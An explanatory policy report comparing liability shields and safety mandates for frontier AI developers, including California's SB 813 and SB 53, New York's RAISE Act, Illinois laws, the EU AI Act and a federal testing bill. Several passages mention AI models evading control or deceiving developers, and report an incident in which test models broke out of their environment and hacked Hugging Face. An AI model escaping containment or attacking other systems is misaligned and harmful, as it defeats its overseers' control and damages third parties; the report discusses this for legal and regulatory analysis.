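| **Condition** | Certificate that the company meets a verification organisation's safety and security standards | Public model card and specification, plus documentation for professionals | Public safety protocol, followed before release, and a transparency report; some exemptions and alternative routes |
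| **Who checks** | Private verification organisation, every year, under a government commission | Nobody in advance; a court if someone sues | Nobody in advance, unless the developer chooses the federal route; a court if someone sues |
| **Protection** | Full protection from tort claims; a rebuttable presumption of due care in the weaker versions | Immunity from civil liability | No liability |
| **Harms covered** | Misuse by others, of any size; in one fallback, only below a ceiling such as $500 million | Errors when a licensed professional uses the product for a client | At least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in property damage, through certain weapons or a model's autonomous criminal conduct |
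| **How protection is lost** | Reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent conduct; loss of the certificate; loss of the certifier's licence | Recklessness or wilful misconduct; a late update that causes the harm | Intentional or reckless conduct; failure to publish the documents or follow the protocol |

At full strength, each shield would defeat ordinary negligence claims over the harms it covers. Those are the most reliable claims victims have today. Lummis and Cunningham went further than Ball by not limiting the protection to tort claims.

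### Small harms or large ones

Ball's ceiling limits complete protection to smaller harms, while Cunningham's threshold limits it to larger ones. Suppose a criminal gives Tarn's model a single instruction to attack a company's network, and the model does everything else. Tarn has met the conditions of both schemes and was careless, but not grossly so. If the attack destroys $100 million of property, only Ball's fallback protects Tarn. If it destroys $3 billion, SB 3444 protects Tarn, and Ball's fallback gives it at most a presumption of care. At $800 million, neither scheme protects Tarn completely.

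A legislator could defend the ceiling by arguing that developers should not have to fight hundreds of modest suits over what their customers do, but should still fear being sued over a catastrophe. That fear may be weaker if the damages would exceed everything the company owns. A defender of Cunningham's threshold could argue that it protects a company that followed its safety plan from a single verdict that might destroy it, while still letting victims of smaller harms sue. But the people harmed most would then have the least recourse, and developers would have less reason to prevent the worst harms.

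But the ceiling is only a fallback. Under Ball's preferred version, a certified developer would have full protection against misuse claims of any size, even over a biological attack that killed thousands of people. Victims of such an attack would be in much the same position as under SB 3444, except that Ball's developer would have had to satisfy an outside auditor every year and could still be liable for gross negligence.

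## What happened to the liability shield in California's SB 813?

SB 813 became law, unlike the RISE Act and Illinois's SB 3444, but its liability shield had been removed by then. State Senator Jerry McNerney rewrote the bill in March 2025 to give certified AI products a complete defence to injury claims. He weakened the defence to a presumption on 1 May 2025 and deleted the presumption on 5 January 2026. Governor Newsom signed the bill on 9 September 2026. CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) reproduces the successive versions, along with the votes and committee reports.

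### A complete defence for certified products

The bill began in February 2025 as a measure on how long occupational therapists must keep patient records. On 26 March McNerney replaced its contents with a scheme for certifying AI. The state's Attorney General would designate at least one private certifier, called a multistakeholder regulatory organization, for a renewable three-year term. Applicants would have to submit a plan for auditing developers and dealing with specific dangers, including cyberattacks, biological weapons and models that escape from their developers. The Attorney General could reject a plan but not change it.

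The certifier would check that developers took "heightened care" and followed best practice. If an AI product injured someone or damaged property, a defendant could defeat the claim by proving that the product was certified at the time, unless the claim was for intentional misconduct.

This went further than Ball's framework, which would have protected developers only when someone else misused a model, and not when the developer had been grossly negligent. McNerney's text also covered malfunctions, and it applied to every kind of AI product, not just frontier models. Companies that bought a certified product could use the defence too. Pillsbury told clients that a certificate could become a "strategic asset" and advised them to consider certification when planning their legal defence and insurance.

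In the waterworks case, a certificate would have saved Tarn its whole expected loss, which was between $19 million and $302 million under the invented odds used earlier.

### The April 2025 hearing

The California Senate Judiciary Committee heard the bill on 29 April. Its staff strongly criticised the defence, arguing that a developer with "near total immunity" would have little reason to look for new dangers beyond what its certifier required. A company that used a certified product might avoid investigating faults, because knowing about them could help a victim show intentional misconduct.

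Staff also expected certifiers to compete for customers by lowering their standards, and noted that the worst penalty a certifier faced was losing its designation. They thought SB 813 set a maximum standard for developers, rather than the minimum that SB 1047 would have set, because a developer had to do only enough to keep its certificate.

They did like the idea of independent experts checking developers' work. They suggested that the trust a certificate earned from customers and government buyers might be reward enough, which is close to where the bill ended up.

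Fathom, the nonprofit where Ball had been a fellow, was the bill's sponsor, which in California means an outside group that backs a bill and campaigns for it. Fathom had a stake in the outcome, because it estimated that only a handful of organisations had the expertise to become certifiers and named itself as one of them. Twenty-one individuals also registered support. A group of academics and civil society experts argued that AI changes too quickly for traditional agencies to regulate easily, and that independent experts could write strong standards while answering to government.

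No AI developer registered in support, and seven organisations registered against the bill. The business groups among them did not object to the legal protection, at least in the passages that staff quoted. They objected to the certifiers:

- The California Chamber of Commerce doubted that the Attorney General's office had the technical expertise to approve certifiers. It complained that the bill left terms such as "heightened care" and "significant harm" undefined, and that it kept industry out of the certifying bodies.
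- TechNet, a trade group for technology companies, wanted California to use established standards bodies such as the International Organization for Standardization. It worried that the certifiers would take an overly academic approach.
- Chamber of Progress, another technology industry group, also opposed the bill, but staff did not report its reasons.

Consumer Attorneys of California, which represents lawyers who sue on behalf of injured people, objected to the protection itself. It pointed out that a company could already tell a court that it had met a certifier's standards, which would count in its favour if the standards were good. If they were poor, the defence would take away victims' rights for no good reason. This is a strong argument, but it leaves out the cost of a trial. A careful company might win because of its certificate and still spend millions of dollars on the case.

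The other three opponents, the California Initiative for Technology & Democracy, the Children's Advocacy Institute and Tech Equity, wrote jointly that the bill would let a developer recklessly cut corners. In their example, an armed AI drone accidentally brings down a passenger plane. The developer would escape liability if the drone's certificate was still valid, even if the certifier had begun to withdraw it. They also opposed handing regulation to private bodies and thought legislators should simply require AI companies to accept regulation.

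McNerney could not satisfy both sides with one change. Weakening the defence would have addressed the consumer lawyers' objections but not the Chamber's. Giving industry a larger role in the certifying bodies would have made the civil-society groups more suspicious of those bodies.

Senator Jerry McNerney, who introduced the bill, mostly moved towards the consumer side's position. He agreed to replace the defence with a rebuttable presumption that a certified product's developer had taken reasonable care. He also agreed that certificates would cover specific products, not whole companies, and that the Attorney General would write conflict-of-interest rules for certifiers. The committee approved the amended bill by 10 votes to 0, with three members not voting. Scott Wiener, who had written SB 1047, voted for it.

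### One crash under four versions of the bill

Staff illustrated the March text with the example of a company that buys certified self-driving software for its fleet. The company notices serious safety problems but puts the cars on the road anyway, and one kills a pedestrian. The pedestrian's family wants to sue both the company and the software's developer.

| Version | Claim against the fleet company | Claim against the developer |
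|---|---|---|
| **26 March 2025** | Fails unless the family proves intentional misconduct | Fails unless the family proves intentional misconduct |
| **1 May 2025** | Ordinary negligence claim | Negligence claim, but the court presumes reasonable care until the family introduces contrary evidence |
| **5 January 2026** | Ordinary negligence claim | Ordinary negligence claim |
| **9 September 2026** | Ordinary negligence claim; an audit may count as evidence | Ordinary negligence claim; an audit may count as evidence |

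Under the March text, both defendants would prove that the software was certified on the day of the crash and would probably win. The family could argue that sending out cars with known faults was intentional misconduct, which the bill did not define. But the fleet company had not meant to kill anyone, and staff called the exception for intentional misconduct "an extremely high bar". They added that a certified companion chatbot could encourage a user's suicide and leave the family in the same position.

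The May text protected only the developer. The fleet company would face an ordinary negligence claim, and its knowledge of the faults would probably be the family's best evidence. To overcome the presumption in the developer's favor, the family would need to introduce "admissible evidence the court finds contrary to the presumption". The family might show, for example, that the developer had ignored the fleet company's reports of the faults.

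The May wording closely resembles California's weaker general presumption, and the family would have needed evidence like that anyway. Its position therefore improved greatly between March and May 2025, but changed very little when McNerney deleted the presumption eight months later.

### Why McNerney deleted the presumption

The weakened bill stalled in the Senate Appropriations Committee. On 12 May 2025 the committee placed it on the suspense file, a list of costly bills that it decides on together, and on 23 May it declined to release the bill. The committee had warned of extra work for the Attorney General's office and possibly for the courts. It reasoned that the presumption might encourage people to pursue claims they would otherwise have dropped, even though the presumption helped defendants.

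McNerney revived the bill on 5 January 2026 with new text that contained no presumption. He also dropped the preamble, in which the Legislature would have declared that reducing litigation risk "encourages investment and fosters innovation". No later version restored any protection from liability.

Neither the Office of Senate Floor Analyses nor the staff of the Assembly Privacy Committee, who analysed the bill in July, gave a reason for the deletion. The Office's *SB 813* (2026), dated 23 January, lists no liability provision among the bill's contents, but its cost estimate describes the presumption as if it were still in the bill.

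One plausible explanation is that the presumption offered developers too little to justify the objections from consumer groups and the court costs that the Appropriations Committee had linked to it. The lists of opponents fit this explanation only loosely. Consumer Attorneys and the civil-society groups were still listed as opponents in January, after the presumption had gone, although some of them had other objections and the list may have been out of date. By July no consumer or civil-society group was on record against the bill, but the bill had also changed in other ways by then.

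In January, Fathom, one of the bill's advocates, still praised SB 813 for combining "legal risk mitigation" with business incentives, although the legal protection was gone. TechNet still opposed the bill and said the new framework "lacks clear incentives". The Senate passed the bill on 27 January by 31 votes to 7.

### From certificates to assessors

The January text kept the certificates but would have given certified developers no legal benefit. A new state commission would have designated private bodies, now called independent verification organisations, to certify AI products. These bodies would have had to define an acceptable level of risk, monitor products after certification, and withdraw certificates from companies that did not fix problems.

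In June, McNerney replaced the certificates with audits. The commission would now publish two levels of standards, one for compliance with existing California law and a more demanding one for products that substantially exceeded it. Both would be voluntary, and verification organisations would specialise in the second.

In the June text, McNerney also made SB 813 take effect only if AB 1405 became law. That bill, by Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, would have created a state register of AI auditors. The register would have listed who could carry out an audit, and McNerney's commission would have decided what standards auditors should apply.

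Assembly staff gave a practical reason for building this system. California legislators had repeatedly proposed compulsory independent audits of AI, but none of these proposals had become law by July 2026. An early version of SB 53, for example, would have required large developers to hire an auditor every year. In a letter opposing AB 1405, business groups had called the AI auditing profession "virtually non-existent" and said that it lacked common standards and rules of professional conduct. Staff concluded that the main obstacle to requiring audits was the lack of a framework for deciding who could audit, what standards they should apply, and how to hold them to account.

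Amendments in August removed most of this structure: the commission, both levels of standards and the link to AB 1405. Assembly Appropriations Committee staff had said that the cost to the state of the commission and its standards was unknown, but probably tens of millions of dollars. California's technology department had warned that the commission's work would overlap with duties the state already had under SB 53.

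On 30 August the Assembly passed the bill by 67 votes to 6, and the Senate accepted the changes by 37 to 0. The Senate's last analysis, which CalMatters reproduces, listed the Business Software Alliance as the only opponent. Anthropic, Fathom and Encode, an AI safety advocacy group, supported the bill.

### What the law does now

The bill's final text, in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), requires California's Government Operations Agency, by 1 January 2028, to publish application requirements for verification organisations, criteria for choosing them, and procedures for suspending or removing them. The agency must consider their technical expertise and their independence from the companies they assess. An organisation may accept payment from those companies at market rates, as long as the payment does not depend on the result.

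The agency must also convene working groups, which have to include safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies, to help identify standards, but it does not have to write its own. Earlier versions required the state to designate at least one certifier. The final law does not expressly require the agency to appoint an assessor and sets no deadline for doing so. GovBuddy's summary of the bill still describes the abandoned commission, so the text of the law is a more reliable source.

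The law takes effect on 1 January 2027. A release from Sen. Jerry McNerney's office, *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, calls the framework voluntary. The law does not require companies to hire a verification organisation or undergo an audit before developing, releasing or using AI in California, and it does not provide for certificates. Verification organisations must report every year on their methods and on changes to their funding, but they do not have to report their findings about the models they assess.

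Only one sentence about lawsuits remains in SB 813, and it doesn't protect anyone from liability. In a lawsuit alleging that an AI system caused harm, the fact that the system was audited against a standard identified under the law is "relevant to, but not conclusive of, the action". SB 1047 would have treated a developer's safety protocol almost the same way. Courts would probably consider such an audit even without the SB 813 sentence, as Consumer Attorneys argued in 2025.

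The law also leaves unclear whether testing a model counts as an audit. It defines a "covered AI audit" as a check on the internal controls a company needs to comply with state law, while verification organisations are supposed to be experts in assessing the risks of the models themselves. The sentence about lawsuits refers only to "an audit", so if a verification organisation tested whether Tarn's model could break into a waterworks, Tarn would have to persuade the court that the test was an audit.

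### What reason to seek an assessment remains

Suppose Tarn hires a verification organisation in 2028, receives a favourable report, and is later sued over the waterworks attack. If the report makes jurors one-tenth less likely to find Tarn careless, its expected loss falls from about $19 million to $17 million using the lower of the earlier odds, or from $302 million to $272 million using the higher. That saving could still justify paying for an assessment, but it is a small fraction of what the original defence offered.

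Under the law, Tarn also still has a legal reason to avoid testing its model too closely, because an unfavourable report could help the victims in court. Under the March 2025 text, Tarn could have tested its model and obtained its certificate with little worry about the results being used against it, because the certificate would usually have defeated the victims' claim.

The Business Software Alliance thought the sentence about audits could create a different kind of pressure. It complained that the law did not define the standards that would carry weight in court, and that voluntary audits might become "a de facto expectation". This could happen if most of Tarn's competitors commissioned audits, but if few did, skipping one would not look unusual. Under the law, failing to meet a standard is also not enough by itself to make a company liable.

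Fathom relied on commercial rewards, arguing that companies verified in California would gain an advantage over their competitors and start a "race to the top". A hospital choosing an AI supplier, for example, might well prefer one that outsiders had examined, and it could require an assessment in its contract. But the final law makes an assessment harder to advertise, because companies get no state-backed certificate to display and the agency must publish a statement that it does not endorse any AI system. The January text would also have had the commission recommend rules for the state's AI purchases, which could have given suppliers a more direct reason to take part.

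Verification organisations may find more customers through laws that require audits, such as Illinois's SB 315. A draft federal bill that Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released in June 2026 would license verification organisations nationally and require large frontier developers to hire one twice a year. A California designation would not automatically qualify an organisation for that work, but it could help show that the organisation was competent.

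## What do direct mandates require, and how are they enforced?

SB 813 leaves Tarn free to decide whether an outsider ever examines its models. Direct mandates remove some of that freedom, though how much varies widely. The mildest require a developer to disclose its safety practices. Others require it to test its models or pay for an outside audit. The strictest would forbid a company to release a model without a regulator's approval, and no US law does that for frontier AI.

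The laws in California, New York and Illinois mainly require a developer to write a safety plan, publish it and follow it. The developer decides how much testing the plan includes, but people often call these laws testing mandates. For example, Digital Policy Alert's *Illinois Governor signed Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) classifies Illinois's SB 315 as a "testing requirement".

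### California: following your own plan

The California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025) has applied since January 2026. Its main duty falls on developers with annual revenue above $500 million, which must "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a frontier AI framework. The framework "describes how the large frontier developer approaches" ten subjects, including how the company decides whether a model has dangerous capabilities, what it does about them, how it uses outside assessors, and how it protects unreleased models from theft.

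The act requires a framework that "describes" a developer's approach, but no provision requires the developer to run a particular test, reach a particular result, or hold back a model that does badly. It encourages but does not require developers to match industry best practice in what they disclose about each model. Any duty to test comes from the developer's own framework, because the state can penalise a large developer that "fails to comply with its own frontier AI framework".

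Suppose Tarn is large enough for this duty to apply. If its framework promises to test every new model before release by having it attack a simulated computer network, Tarn breaks the law by skipping a test. A breach would be much harder to prove if the framework promised only to assess cyber risks "as appropriate". Tarn can also change its framework without anyone's consent, but it must publish a materially changed version, with a justification, within 30 days.

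The act probably requires at least some assessment, since it defines a framework as protocols to "manage, assess, and mitigate catastrophic risks", and a document that provided for no assessment would hardly qualify. But a company that wrote that it didn't use outside assessors would arguably have described its approach to them.

SB 53 is still useful because the leading developers were already publishing frameworks voluntarily, and the law makes the commitments in them enforceable. But it also gives a company's lawyers a reason to remove specific promises from its framework.

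The framework has to deal only with "catastrophic risk", which the act defines narrowly. A single incident must threaten death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in property damage. It must also happen in one of the following ways:

- The model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
- The model carries out a cyberattack, or conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, with no meaningful human oversight.
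- The model evades the control of its developer or user.

A criminal who directs Tarn's model step by step through a cyberattack doesn't fit the second description. The act therefore doesn't require Tarn's framework to cover the kind of malware that locked the hospital's computers, however much damage it might do. The waterworks attack would ordinarily count only if the model had done most of the work alone, as under Illinois's SB 3444.

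#### What the public and the state learn

A developer must publish a transparency report when it releases a new model. A large developer's report must summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results, and how much outside evaluators were involved. The developer may redact trade secrets and security details, but it must give a reason and keep the full version for five years.

State officials receive some information that the public does not. Every three months, large developers normally send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from models they use internally. Every frontier developer must report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident puts someone in imminent danger of death or serious injury, the developer must report it to an appropriate authority within 24 hours of discovering it.

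An employee might reveal that Tarn had skipped a test it promised to run, even if these documents don't. SB 53 therefore protects staff who work on these risks if they tell the Attorney General about a violation or a serious danger. If Tarn punishes one of them and the employee shows that the report contributed to the punishment, Tarn must prove by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have acted the same way without the report. Most defendants in civil cases face a lower standard.

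The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, and only the Attorney General can seek it. The act does "not limit any rights or remedies under existing law", so the hospital could still sue Tarn for negligence and use a broken promise in Tarn's framework as evidence.

### New York: a similar law with a regulator

New York's legislature originally passed a stronger bill, the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, which required an annual independent audit with a published summary, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 on the understanding that legislators would amend it. She complained that the bill imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for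 Frontier AI Developers* (2026). She signed the amended version on 27 March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027.

The final RAISE Act requires the same frameworks and transparency reports as SB 53 and uses the same definition of catastrophic risk, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. It no longer requires audits. Legislators also cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million for a first violation and from $30 million to $3 million for later ones, according to AI Law Wiki's *New York RAISE Act Amendments* (2026). The core of the law is still the requirement to "have a safety plan," according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*.

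New York's and California's laws differ more in enforcement. New York is creating an office within its Department of Financial Services, which ordinarily supervises banks and insurers. The office can write rules as well as enforce the act, so it may eventually require more than the provisions New York shares with California. Davis Polk's *New York joins California* explains that the state's Attorney General will also enforce some of the duties.

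A large developer must file a statement identifying itself and, if it is privately held, its owners before it develops, deploys or operates a frontier model in New York. Large developers will also share the cost of administering these filings. Developers have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, while California usually allows 15 days. Cybersecurity Law Report's *Preparing for Compliance With the NY Raise Act* sets out these requirements. AlgeriaTech's *What the RAISE Act Does* notes that private individuals cannot sue under the act, so the hospital would have to rely on ordinary tort law there too.

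### The European Union: testing by law

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires testing whether or not a developer has promised it. Article 55 applies to general-purpose models with "systemic risk". A model is presumed to belong in this category if it was trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold. The European Commission can add other models, and a developer can argue that its own model doesn't belong in the category.

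Tarn would have to evaluate such a model using state-of-the-art protocols, and conduct and document adversarial testing, in which people deliberately try to make the model misbehave. A written plan with no tests would not be enough to comply. Tarn would also have to assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure.

The act gives little detail about which tests to run or what results are acceptable. A code of practice published in 2025 supplies much of that detail, and developers can follow it to show that they comply. Those that sign the code agree to use independent outside evaluators in many cases, but signing is voluntary. A developer that does not sign must still meet the legal duties and show in another way that it has done so.

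The Commission enforces these duties itself. It can demand documents, evaluate a model, and order a developer to restrict or withdraw it. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a company with €20 billion in turnover could be fined up to €600 million. The act gives injured people no new right to damages and leaves existing compensation law in place.

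### Illinois: an auditor every year

SB 315 closely follows the California and New York laws but adds the compulsory audit that New York dropped. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, call this "a significant step further" than either state's law. Whistleblower protections and a duty to file a disclosure with the state begin in January 2027, and the framework and audit duties begin a year later (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026).

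An auditor checks whether the developer has complied. A competent auditor should notice if Tarn's engineers skipped the simulated attack that Tarn promised in its framework, but might have nothing to object to if the framework never mentioned one. An outside audit is therefore not always a stronger requirement than a duty to test. An Illinois auditor may carefully verify a weak plan, while the European law requires real testing but lets the developer do much of it. SB 1047 would have required both testing and an outside audit.

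The delay gives the small AI auditing profession time to grow, but California's assessors may not be available in time for Illinois's first audits. California has until the day Illinois's audit duty begins to publish its application requirements.

Only the Illinois Attorney General can enforce the act. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) lists maximum penalties of $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Davis Wright Tremaine argues that California, New York and Illinois have together set a de facto national standard, because developers offer the same models across the country. If so, one state's audit requirement could affect how a company does safety work everywhere.

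### The federal bill: government testers

Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced a different kind of mandate on 29 September 2025, the day Newsom signed SB 53. The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (U.S. Congress, 2025) would give the Department of Energy 90 days to set up a programme for testing advanced AI systems, with some of the testing classified. Its testers would have to match the skill of sophisticated attackers. They would look for signs that a system might escape control, deceive its operators, threaten critical infrastructure or help a foreign adversary build weapons.

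The bill covers anyone who develops, owns or substantially modifies a system trained with more than 10^26 operations, whatever their revenue. A covered company would have to take part and, on request, hand over its code, its training data and the model's weights, which are the numbers that determine how the model behaves. It could not release the system, even as a free download, until it met these requirements. The penalty for a violation would be at least $1 million a day, with no upper limit.

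A developer would not have to pass the tests, however. The department would give Tarn a formal report on the risks it found, and Tarn could then lawfully release the model. Like any unfavourable test result, the report could help victims in a later lawsuit, but they might struggle to obtain it if the tests were classified. The bill doesn't mention private lawsuits or state law, but some 2026 federal proposals combine safety duties with limits on one or the other.

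The bill also does not say how long the department could take over its tests, or whether Tarn would have to wait for the results before release. A slow programme could therefore delay a launch or have little effect on it, depending on how officials interpreted "participate". Chemical Facility Security News' *Review* (2025) pointed out that the bill gave the department no formal regulatory power and no new money, but argued that compulsory disclosure backed by penalties amounted to regulation anyway. It expected the programme to grow into an active regulator.

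The sponsors seem to have had that possibility in mind. The department would have 360 days to recommend a permanent system of federal oversight, including options for certification and licensing. It would also develop options for preventing or managing artificial superintelligence, including nationalisation. The testing programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

### The five compared

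| | Who is covered | What they must do | Who enforces | Maximum penalty | Private lawsuits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **California SB 53** (in force since January 2026) | Developers of models above 10^26 operations; main duties only above $500 million in annual revenue | Publish and follow their own safety framework; summarise risk assessments at release; report incidents | Attorney General | $1 million per violation | Existing claims continue; only the Attorney General can seek the penalty |
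| **New York RAISE Act** (from January 2027) | Frontier developers; main duties only above $500 million in annual revenue | Same framework and reports as California; file a disclosure statement; report incidents within 72 hours | New financial services office and Attorney General | $1 million, then $3 million | No right to sue under the act |
| **EU AI Act, systemic-risk duties** (since August 2025) | Developers of general-purpose models presumed or designated to pose systemic risk, usually above 10^25 operations | Evaluate models, including adversarial testing; reduce risks; report incidents; keep models secure | European Commission | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | No new right to damages; existing claims continue |
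| **Illinois SB 315** (audits from January 2028) | Main duties on frontier developers above $500 million in annual revenue | Publish a safety framework; hire an independent auditor every year | Attorney General | $1 million, then $3 million | Only the Attorney General can enforce the act |
| **Risk Evaluation Act** (not enacted) | Anyone who develops, owns or substantially modifies a system above 10^26 operations | Take part in government testing before release; hand over code, data and weights on request | Not specified; Energy Department runs the testing | No maximum; at least $1 million a day | Not mentioned |

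### Approval before release

Under approval regulation, a company may not sell a product, or in some cases develop it, until a regulator has accepted experimental evidence that it is safe. *Certified Safe* (2024) argues in detail for applying this to frontier AI, using the US Federal Aviation Administration's certification of new types of aircraft as its main model.

In 1937 the S.E. Massengill Company sold a liquid version of a common treatment for strep throat, mainly for children. Its laboratory had checked the flavour, appearance and fragrance but not whether the liquid was poisonous. The medicine contained a toxic chemical used in antifreeze, and more than 100 people died. In 1938 Congress required companies to submit evidence that a new drug was safe before they sold it. The case illustrates the weakness in laws like SB 53, because Massengill did test its product. If the law had required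 the company only to publish a testing plan and follow it, Massengill could have complied and still sold the poisonous medicine.

Under the proposed scheme, Tarn would need permission before it trained any model above a large computing threshold. Its application would describe the model, forecast how its capabilities would develop, and show that Tarn had agreed security measures in place. During training, the regulator would list the requirements for release, and Tarn would plan experiments to show that the model met each one. Tarn would then run them, and the regulator would check the results. If the model met every requirement, Tarn would receive a document stating the conditions of lawful release and the precautions it had to maintain afterwards.

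*Certified Safe* gives several reasons to think requiring approval could work. Developers build frontier models in broadly similar stages, so a regulator could insert checks between them. Few companies can afford to train such models, so the regulator would receive few applications. Approval would also force developers to reveal what they know about their models, and would let the regulator require protection against theft from the start.

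When a mandate applies also matters. In July 2026, models that OpenAI was still testing broke out of their testing environment and hacked into Hugging Face, another AI company. At least one of the models had never been released. A rule that applied only at release would have come too late to prevent the attack. A regulator with power over training could have inspected that environment beforehand, though it might have missed the flaw.

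The most serious difficulty, which *Certified Safe* acknowledges, is deciding what a model must demonstrate and finding experiments to test it. A regulator can require an aircraft wing to bear a specified load, but nobody has a comparable measure of whether a model will help someone attack a waterworks. Tarn could show that its testers had failed to get that help, but an ingenious user might succeed a month later. A strict regulator might approve nothing, and a lenient one might give the public unjustified confidence. The proposal therefore recommends that agencies and researchers improve evaluations and start defining the conditions for release before any approval scheme begins.

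It also warns that companies might secretly use unapproved models internally, that a computing threshold might catch harmless models, and that the process might slow American developers down. Much depends on details such as review deadlines and the evidence required. Congress's first drug approval law, passed in 1938, gave the Food and Drug Administration only 60 days to reject an unsafe drug. Lawmakers extended that to 180 days in 1962, when they also required clinical trials of effectiveness.

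*Certified Safe* reports only two deaths in American commercial aviation since 2010, with more than ten million flights a year. It was published before a collision over Washington killed 67 people in January 2025. Its count also leaves out two Boeing 737 MAX crashes in Indonesia and Ethiopia, which killed 346 people in 2018 and 2019 after the Federal Aviation Administration had certified the aircraft. Certification has probably helped make flying safe, but pilot training, air traffic control and accident investigation are also reasons for that safety. AI regulators would start without the decades of engineering knowledge behind aircraft certification.

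### Enforcement so far

By late November 2026, there was no public report of a penalty under SB 53. The New York and Illinois laws had not taken effect, and the federal bill was still in committee in June, according to LegisLetter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*. The European duties have applied since August 2025, but the Commission could not fine developers for breaking them until August 2026.

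In September 2026 the Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 by failing to publish risk assessments it had committed to publishing, including for "loss of control" dangers (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*). Because the accusation rests on OpenAI's own commitments, a company with a vaguer framework would have been harder to accuse.

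Another weakness is that SB 53 did not cover the hack of Hugging Face. Wiener called this a mistake, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). The hack was excluded partly because the act generally counts an event as a critical safety incident only if it involves death or injury, or harm on a catastrophic scale. The act also counts a model deceiving its developer, but only if the deception shows a materially greater catastrophic risk and did not come from an evaluation designed to provoke it. The state might still have a claim if OpenAI promised secure testing in its framework and failed to provide it, because a developer can breach its framework without anyone being hurt.

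California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November over the hack, but relied on older, more general laws. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* reported that he accuses the company of creating a public nuisance and violating the state's Unfair Competition Law by failing to secure and monitor its testing. Bonta called the hack "only one of 80 known incidents". The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reported that he considers the hack "entirely foreseeable" on the grounds that OpenAI knew its models were dangerous and tested them in a flawed environment. Neither account mentions a claim under SB 53.

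OpenAI replied that the suit singled it out over a problem that every major AI laboratory had identified. The court has not yet ruled on any of the allegations.

The remedies may explain Bonta's choice. He wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up profits from the conduct he calls risky, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (Bonk, 2026) reports that the state is also seeking $2,500 per violation, along with compulsory monitoring and secure testing. SB 53 allows a far larger penalty per violation, but its enforcement clause provides only for a penalty, not for an order to test more safely.

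Florida has no frontier AI law like California's, but its Attorney General, James Uthmeier, has asked a court for a temporary order to stop OpenAI's work on frontier models unless a third party oversees it, according to Tom's Hardware's *California subpoenas OpenAI over rogue AI agents conducting hacking attacks*. If the court grants the order, OpenAI will face a stricter condition than California, New York or Illinois has imposed on any company.

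OpenAI has proposed that SB 53 require developers to monitor models during training and evaluation for conduct that could bypass another company's security and expose its confidential information, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*. If legislators agreed, a California developer would have to do this monitoring even if its own framework had never promised it.

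## Who took which side, and who has moved?

Industry and safety groups are each divided over liability shields. At the SB 813 hearing, a safety nonprofit backed the shield and technology trade groups opposed the bill. OpenAI and Anthropic have backed rival bills, and safety groups disagree about whether developers should get any legal protection. Some of the most active organisations have also changed their positions.

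| | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| **OpenAI** | Proposed voluntary federal testing in return for legal protection; lobbied against California's SB 53 | Backed Illinois's liability shield in April, disavowed it in May and called for compulsory national rules in September |
| **Anthropic** | Endorsed SB 53 | Opposed the Illinois shield; endorsed compulsory audits in Illinois |
| **Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA)** | Estimated large federal savings from overriding state AI laws | Opposed Connecticut's AI law; still wants a single national standard |
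| **Fathom** | Campaigned for certification in return for legal protection | Supported SB 813 after the legal protection had gone |

### OpenAI's reversals

OpenAI asked for legal protection in March 2025, in its submission for the Trump administration's AI Action Plan. Lehane (2025), the company's vice president of global affairs, proposed a voluntary partnership in which federal agencies could test models on secure premises. Participating companies would get easier access to government contracts, safeguards for the information they shared, and "liability protections including preemption" from state rules on frontier model security. He gave SB 1047 as an example of such a rule.

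Lehane complained that state legislators had already introduced 781 AI bills that year. He argued that a patchwork of state laws would help China, because states can enforce their laws more easily against American companies than against Chinese ones. In an interview in Insurance Journal (2025), he suggested that the US AI Safety Institute, a federal body, could be the main contact for companies that volunteered.

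He did not say whether victims would lose the right to sue. If companies were protected only from laws like SB 1047, the hospital could still have sued Tarn for negligence. But the word "including" suggests that OpenAI wanted broader protection, and Lehane also objected to the uncertainty that "state-based liability regimes" created. On the broadest reading, Tarn could have avoided the hospital's claim by letting federal testers examine its model, whatever they found.

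*OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that OpenAI lobbied against SB 53 that summer. In a public letter to Newsom, the company warned about the cost to small firms: "Large firms can absorb those costs; early-stage teams often cannot." The final act largely met this objection by reserving its main duties for the largest developers.

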